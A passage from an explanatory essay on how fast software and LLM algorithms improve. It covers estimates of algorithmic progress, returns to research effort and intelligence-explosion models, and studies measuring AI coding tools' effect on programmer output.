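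A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* defended the older statistics. The commenter argued that the data include many models from different years with similar amounts of computation, so the fit should have shown no progress if the later ones were no better. That is right in principle, but later models nearly always used more computation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more computation.

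### Better data and one-off savings

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers improved the training text more than the methods, replacing raw web pages with heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models for training. But he sees signs that new methods began to matter more in 2025, including better trial-and-error training and larger changes to network designs.

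*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, describes an experiment that separates the effects of model design and training data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the design of GPT-2 with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and a text collection from 2019 with collections from 2025. The older collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer ones draw on the whole web, and their makers trained programs to predict which pages would improve a model. The result suggests that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the data, though Patel and Han call this a naive interpretation.

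Whether better data counts as software progress depends on where it comes from. A program that selects useful pages is software, and anyone can run it again. Paying experts to write new material is closer to buying an input, and the cost can grow with the amount. Better data is less likely to explain the older rate of threefold a year than the newer rates, because the older study measured how well models predict a fixed set of texts. A carefully chosen training collection probably helps more with exam questions than with predicting old newspaper articles.

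Byrnes accepts that the Transformer was a large advance and that good data matters. But he estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to a gain of less than 10-fold, or about 30 percent a year. He also suspects that some higher estimates count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and delays in sending data between them reduce the share of computing power in use from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers then bring the share back up to 60 percent, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but a count of the company's chips already includes that computing power as hardware.

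Byrnes tested his view on nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from optimisation for the particular machines and 8-fold from better data. On that split, software improved by 93 percent a year if better data is included, and by 43 percent if it is not, which is almost exactly the rate of Moore's law. The split is a rough guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models.

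One reader replied that recent models use more than 40 new techniques, while Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six. The reader estimated that one of these techniques, a training method called Muon, by itself roughly halves the computation needed. A co-author answered that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023, before many of these techniques appeared. Another reader objected to leaving out training on human feedback and on long chains of reasoning. These techniques let a small model match a larger one trained without them, so we can express their effect as a saving in computation.

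A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a cleaner test, because the text and the target loss are both fixed. Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a small version of GPT-2 to that loss in the shortest time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, which over about two years is between fivefold and sixfold a year. Better data can't explain any of this gain, but some of it comes from tuning the program to its hardware. That tuning has a limit, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. A small model that many people have just begun to optimise also offers easy gains, as enwik8 did in the first weeks of the Hutter Prize.

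### Models tuned to benchmarks

Calgary contestants wrote special code for one fax scan, and AI developers have similar reasons to prepare their models for well-known benchmarks. They may train on similar questions, and the benchmark questions themselves may end up in the training text. Later models have had more opportunity for this, so a study that holds a benchmark score fixed will exaggerate progress. Ho thinks the effect is real but moderate, because models also get better at tasks nobody trained them for.

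New benchmarks can bias the comparison too. Scher's index includes tests of how well a model uses other software tools, which few developers had in mind in 2023, so the index understates how well older models could do the tasks of their own time.

Training computation also leaves out the computation used to run a model. Recent models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which improves their scores but takes more computation for each question. If a study counts only training computation, the whole improvement looks like more efficient training. As a partial check, Scher cites separate work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the price of running models at a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and for competition between companies, they attributed about threefold a year to better software. This is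 a reason to doubt the highest estimates, although it doesn't measure training efficiency directly.

### Whether progress has accelerated

The 2011 dispute was about the Singularity, which would require more than steady exponential growth. Progress would have to speed up as machines took over the work of improving software. A straight line on the combined benchmark scale already represents exponential growth in computation saved, so an upward bend would mean faster-than-exponential growth.

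Ho, Denain and colleagues found an acceleration in April 2024, when the best models went from gaining 0.35 units of capability a year to gaining 0.69. But when they applied their method to simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. A study of a different measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, found a similar change in 2024, which makes a false positive less likely. But capability also depends on how much computation developers use, so faster gains don't show that software itself improved faster. Models that reason at length also arrived later that year, and one important new technique can speed up gains temporarily.

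### Returns to research effort

Economists ask how much research each improvement in software takes. They measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. For example, doubling the total research quadruples efficiency if *r* is 2, but raises it by 41 percent if *r* is 0.5.

With human researchers, progress can be exponential at any value of *r* as long as research effort also grows exponentially. If the number of researchers stops growing, each doubling of the total research effort to date takes longer than the last, and progress slows. A long record of exponential progress may therefore be due as much to a growing workforce as to the nature of software.

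The value of *r* becomes crucial if AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers. Twice as much efficiency then means twice as much research per year. Each doubling of efficiency requires more research than the last, but the systems also work faster, and *r* determines which effect is larger. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

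| Returns to research effort | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Resulting progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 8 times as long | slowing |
| 0.5 | twice as long | linear |
| 0.83 | 15 percent longer | between linear and exponential |
| 1 | the same | exponential |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | faster than exponential |

If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes one year, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. No real process can do that, so the model must break down at some point, but the example shows why researchers care whether *r* is above or below 1.

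Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates *r* for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains, and the paper converts these points into computation, much as in the earlier chess example. It measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Its estimate of *r* for Stockfish is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

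The median estimates of *r* for image recognition, satisfiability solvers, linear programming and learning by trial and error are all above 1, though none significantly. Each estimate combines a single average growth rate for software with a count of how many people published on the subject. The growth rates include those of Fichte and colleagues and of Koch and colleagues. One data point isn't enough to tell whether *r* stayed constant or whether the model fits. Some of the estimates also measure something other than the quantity in the model. The one for image recognition, for example, concerns the computation needed to train a program, while the speed of automated research would depend on the computation needed to run one. Epoch AI puts *r* at about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

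In an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered such figures too low for AI. They pointed out that estimates of *r* for AI had assumed software progress of threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold and research effort is unchanged, *r* roughly doubles, because tenfold is 3.3 doublings and threefold is 1.6. That would put *r* above 1 on most estimates.

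Ho agrees with the correction but thinks another one works in the opposite direction. If much of the measured progress came from training ever larger Transformers, research effort doesn't deserve all the credit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings, but a gain of only 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, for small models. Crediting research with only the smaller gain would cut *r* by nearly two thirds, which more than cancels Eth and Davidson's correction. This is probably too severe, since researchers had to invent the Transformer before anyone could scale it up. With both corrections, *r* could be above or below 1, depending on how much of the gain we credit to research.

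Experiments also need computation, which the simple model ignores. An automated researcher could think of a thousand new training methods in a day, but it would have to train models to find out which ones work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also understate an improvement, as they did with the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. If computation for experiments stays fixed, the extra researchers may spend much of their time waiting for results. The Stockfish estimate can't separate researchers' labor from computation, because the tests it counts as research effort are themselves computation.

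Ho concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is less likely than he used to think, though he puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in a year at about 15 percent. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether running out of useful training data could also hold back automated researchers. AI systems might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The essay concludes that such shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating over time.

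There is little direct evidence yet on whether the loop can sustain itself. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, asked six AI models to improve on the NanoGPT speedrun as it stood in March 2026, after 78 records, and let them spend up to $10,000 on computation. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 percent of extra speed, mostly on ideas that failed. At that average, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

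A late record is a hard test because earlier contestants had already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises a program to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, since many observers report that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, agents can save people a lot of work on a new program without speeding up progress on an old one. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces a paper by nine economists, two of them from METR, with a series of simple models of how AI could speed up AI research. It examines whether to expect an acceleration beyond the rapid growth of the past five years, which depends on how much of the harder work AI systems learn to do.

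## Studies of programmers' work: tools, output and waste

Bytes, seconds and training computation don't measure the gain when an AI agent saves an engineer a day's work. In 2011, Goertzel had this kind of progress in mind when he compared the games he had written in the 1980s with what a small team could now build. He also suggested how such progress could become exponential.

### Building on other people's libraries

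In the comments under *Is Software Improving Exponentially?*, Goertzel argued that each generation of teams can package its work in libraries of reusable code, so the next generation starts where the last one stopped. Small teams could then take on larger and larger projects even if programmers got no better. He cared about small teams because large ones tend to be less productive, and he wouldn't have wanted more than about 20 people on an AGI project.

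Reusing earlier software can make programs grow exponentially or linearly. Suppose a team can combine ten parts in one project, and the first team combines ten routines. If each later team combines ten products like the previous team's, the products contain 10, 100 and 1,000 routines. If each later team instead adds ten new routines to one earlier product, they contain 10, 20 and 30. Goertzel wrote only that exponential growth "may be possible" through reuse, and he gave no figures for distinguishing the two cases.

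A working programmer replied that tools had hardly changed: people could earn a living with the text editor Emacs in 1991 and still could in 2011, and visual programming environments looked much as they had 15 years earlier. But the programmer agreed that there were more libraries and more free software, and that web searches had replaced expensive reference books. These points support most of Goertzel's argument, which depends much more on what programmers can reuse than on how they enter code.

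### Brooks and the limits of better tools

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), an essay that seemed to rule out exponential improvement, divided the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. The essential work is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together. The accidental work is expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting a machine to run the result. Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

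Brooks argued that a tool can save only the time spent on the work it replaces. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes more than nine tenths of the time, and Brooks thought earlier inventions had already removed too much of it for that. The most important of these was the high-level language, which most observers credited with at least a fivefold gain. Spread over the 30 years before his essay, a fivefold gain is 5.5 percent a year. By his account, the price-performance of hardware had improved a millionfold over 30 years, or 58 percent a year.

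The essay is a weaker case against exponential growth than the commenter supposed. Brooks wrote that we can't expect "twofold gains every two years", but he also thought that many smaller innovations together should yield a tenfold improvement. If that happened every decade, productivity would grow by 26 percent a year, which is exponential, though slower than Moore's law.

Goertzel agreed that teams now spend more of their time on essential difficulties, but he argued that a library can contain solutions to those too, so later teams don't have to solve them again. Brooks had already partly accepted this view. He called the growing mass market for software the most profound long-run trend in his field, because a program with *n* users multiplies the productivity of its developers by *n*.

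Part of the gain from reuse came from customers lowering their requirements. He observed that companies rejected ready-made payroll programs as unsuitable in the 1950s and 1960s but were buying them by the 1980s, although the programs had not become much more adaptable. A company that had paid $2 million for a computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a customised payroll program. A later buyer of a $50,000 machine could not, so it changed its payroll procedures to suit the ready-made program.

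### Why the obvious measures fail

Lines of code are easy to count but don't reliably measure output. A programmer who replaces 500 lines with one call to a library has probably improved the program. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, lines of code rose by 30 percent after the companies introduced AI agents, but the rate at which the companies completed tasks and features didn't change significantly.

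Function points are an attempt to count what a program does for its users, regardless of the length of its code. An analyst counts the inputs, outputs, queries, stored files and links to other programs, and gives more points to the complicated ones. If a shop splits its order form into three screens, the count can go up even though the only change for customers is more clicking. Function points also miss some improvements, such as gains in speed. The solvers that Koch and colleagues tested became 50 times faster on whole-number problems, but a program can get faster without gaining any function points.

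Economists often estimate output by dividing sales revenue by a price index. If revenue stays the same and prices halve, they conclude that output has doubled. Software also changes from one version to the next, so they adjust the price for quality. One way is to compare the programs on sale, estimate how much more buyers pay for each feature, and treat added features as a price cut. If more expensive word processors have more commands, a publisher that adds 50 commands nobody uses and keeps its price the same will appear to have lowered it.

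Mass sales cause another problem, because nearly all the cost of software is in writing it. If a publisher sells ten times as many copies at a tenth of the price, output per programmer rises tenfold by this method. The new customers benefit, but the program is no better and took as much work to write.

Counts of activity over several years are easier to find than measures of value. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) charts public activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share and coordinate their work. The numbers of new projects and accepted changes both rose roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then accelerated from early 2025. These are totals for the whole site, so growth in the number of programmers using it could produce the same pattern even if each did no more than before.

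### Does software waste faster hardware?

Jaron Lanier, a critic of Kurzweil, argued in his manifesto on Edge that software follows a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs become slower and more bloated as processors get faster. Others call this Wirth's law, after the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, who made a similar complaint in 1995. Lanier gave the example of indexing the files on his laptop, which had once taken about an hour but ten years later, on a far faster laptop, had to run overnight. He also said that computers responded more slowly to a keypress than they had 15 years earlier, but he gave no measurements.

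The newer laptop also held far more data, so the indexing example is not a fair test of the software. If the files grow a hundredfold and the machine becomes ten times faster, an unchanged program will take ten times as long. Lanier himself gave this as part of the explanation, and noted that disk capacity had grown faster than read speed.

His other explanations do concern the software. Large programs accumulate old code, and programmers spend more and more effort on small incompatibilities between the pieces. Faster processors also create demand for new versions, so programmers work in a hurry and rarely plan ahead to make later programmers' work easier.

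In 2020, Charles Leiserson and colleagues measured how much speed is lost to convenient programming. They multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns, on a modern computer with 18 cores. A simple Python program took about seven hours. Rewriting it in C, a language closer to the machine's instructions, made it 47 times faster. After they also used all the cores, arranged the work to suit the computer's memory and used its special instructions for arithmetic, the program took less than half a second. The total speed-up was about 60,000-fold, as much as Moore's law provides in 32 years.

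This shows how much speed a programmer can give up, but not how much programmers usually do. Someone who needs to multiply large tables in Python would normally call a library that specialists have tuned. Reusing such code can recover much of the lost speed and keep the convenience, at least for common operations. The unusual parts of a program, which nobody has tuned, can stay slow.

Brooks thought that using up hardware in this way was often sensible. In the 1960s people complained loudly about the memory and processor time that operating systems used, but he considered operating systems an excellent use of cheaper machines. Jeff Atwood's *Software: It's a Gas* describes a similar view from Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Myhrvold said in 1997 that software expands to fill whatever space it has, and that customers' rising expectations absorb the benefits.

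A slower program is therefore often a trade for features or cheaper development, but the people who have to wait don't always benefit from the trade. If a programmer saves a 40-hour week by leaving a one-second delay in a program that a million people start every day, the users together lose about 278 hours each day. The company profits, but the software may be worse for almost everyone who uses it.

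### More code than finished software

AI coding tools allow a better test of output, because researchers can compare the same programmers before and after they adopt the tools. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because many were probably using AI privately.

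They studied three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, a synchronous agent writes and edits code alongside the programmer, and an asynchronous agent takes a task and works on it alone. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three. The last column spreads each gain evenly over four years:

| What they counted | Growth after adoption | Equivalent yearly rate |
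| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold | 104% |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold | 41% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold | 29% |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5-fold | 26% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold | 11% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3-fold | 7% |

The yearly rates are rough because the tools did not arrive at even intervals. But the same developers' output grew much faster than Moore's law in lines of code, and at about a sixth of the Moore's law rate in releases. The gain from AI tools has passed Brooks's tenfold limit in lines of code but is far below it in releases. Releases may understate the gain, since a version with twice as many new features still counts as one release.

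Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. Each stage of the work needs the output of the previous stage and some human effort, such as checking, and it is hard to replace one with more of the other. They use the results for autocomplete to estimate how hard. If the output of the previous stage grows by a factor of *x* and human effort stays the same, a standard formula with their values implies that the next stage's output grows by a factor of (0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Doubling the previous stage's output therefore raises the next stage's by 43 percent, and even an unlimited increase raises it by only 59 percent. Agents did better than this at several middle stages, probably because they also take over some of the later work. The bottleneck could therefore ease as the tools improve.

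New releases also matter only if people use them. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, and found that the totals were flat or falling. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

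The share of code that AI writes is an even less reliable guide to progress. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised programmers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6 percent.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the pull requests each completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Among those with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

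That figure includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers there whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 percent, which could be due to chance, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Conditions at the company also favoured AI, with no limit on spending for the tools, so they consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

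The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in output. Output rose by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. This roughly fits Lanier's complaint about old code, though the newer projects also used more modern languages.

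Code review became the bottleneck because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. The company did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but He and colleagues couldn't measure long-term defects or how easy the code will be to maintain. Chen and Stratton found a similar problem across their 700 companies. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average review there lengthened from 7.0 to 10.5 days.

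AI tools also complicate the definition of software progress, because they replace some of a programmer's work with computation. From July 2025 to April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A programmer who achieves more by using far more computing power is more productive, but the gain was not made on fixed hardware.

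### METR's trials

None of these studies assigned the tools at random, so the developers who adopted them may have differed from the rest in other ways. METR avoided this problem in early 2025 by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. Sixteen experienced programmers did the tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Yet they thought AI had sped them up, overestimating its help by about 40 percentage points.

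METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the larger problem is that some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The tasks on which AI helped most were probably missing, so the true gain is likely to be larger.

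Surveys don't have this problem, but they rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, which saves a lot of time on something that matters little to the project. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value.

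### One step or a steady rate

Most of these studies compare work with AI to work without it, which gives a single ratio. If a tool doubles a programmer's output once and never improves, output then stays level. Output grows exponentially only if new tools keep multiplying it by a similar factor over similar periods.

He and colleagues found a gain that grew from 1.51-fold after three months of use to 1.55-fold after six and 1.99-fold after nine. The developers may have been learning to use the tools, in which case growth should eventually level off. Or the tools may have improved, and could keep improving. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by looking for jumps after three new models came out. They found jumps, but also one just as large in a month without a new model, so the test couldn't show which explanation was right.

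Demirer and colleagues' results for successive tools also depend on whether output is measured in commits or releases. Autocomplete raised commits 1.4-fold, adding synchronous agents brought the total to 2.4-fold, and adding asynchronous agents brought it to 2.8-fold. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent and synchronous agents added 20 percent, which leaves almost nothing for asynchronous agents. In METR's survey, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold in March 2027. That would mean progress is slowing, but the 2025 figure is a recollection and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

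METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that could produce a proper series of measurements over time. Participants in a pilot had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI best. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If every new generation of models brought a similar gain at regular intervals, progress on this task would be exponential. So far there is only one such comparison, and it doesn't show how either model compares with working unaided.

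Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that another METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for acceleration and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that the team considered most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.
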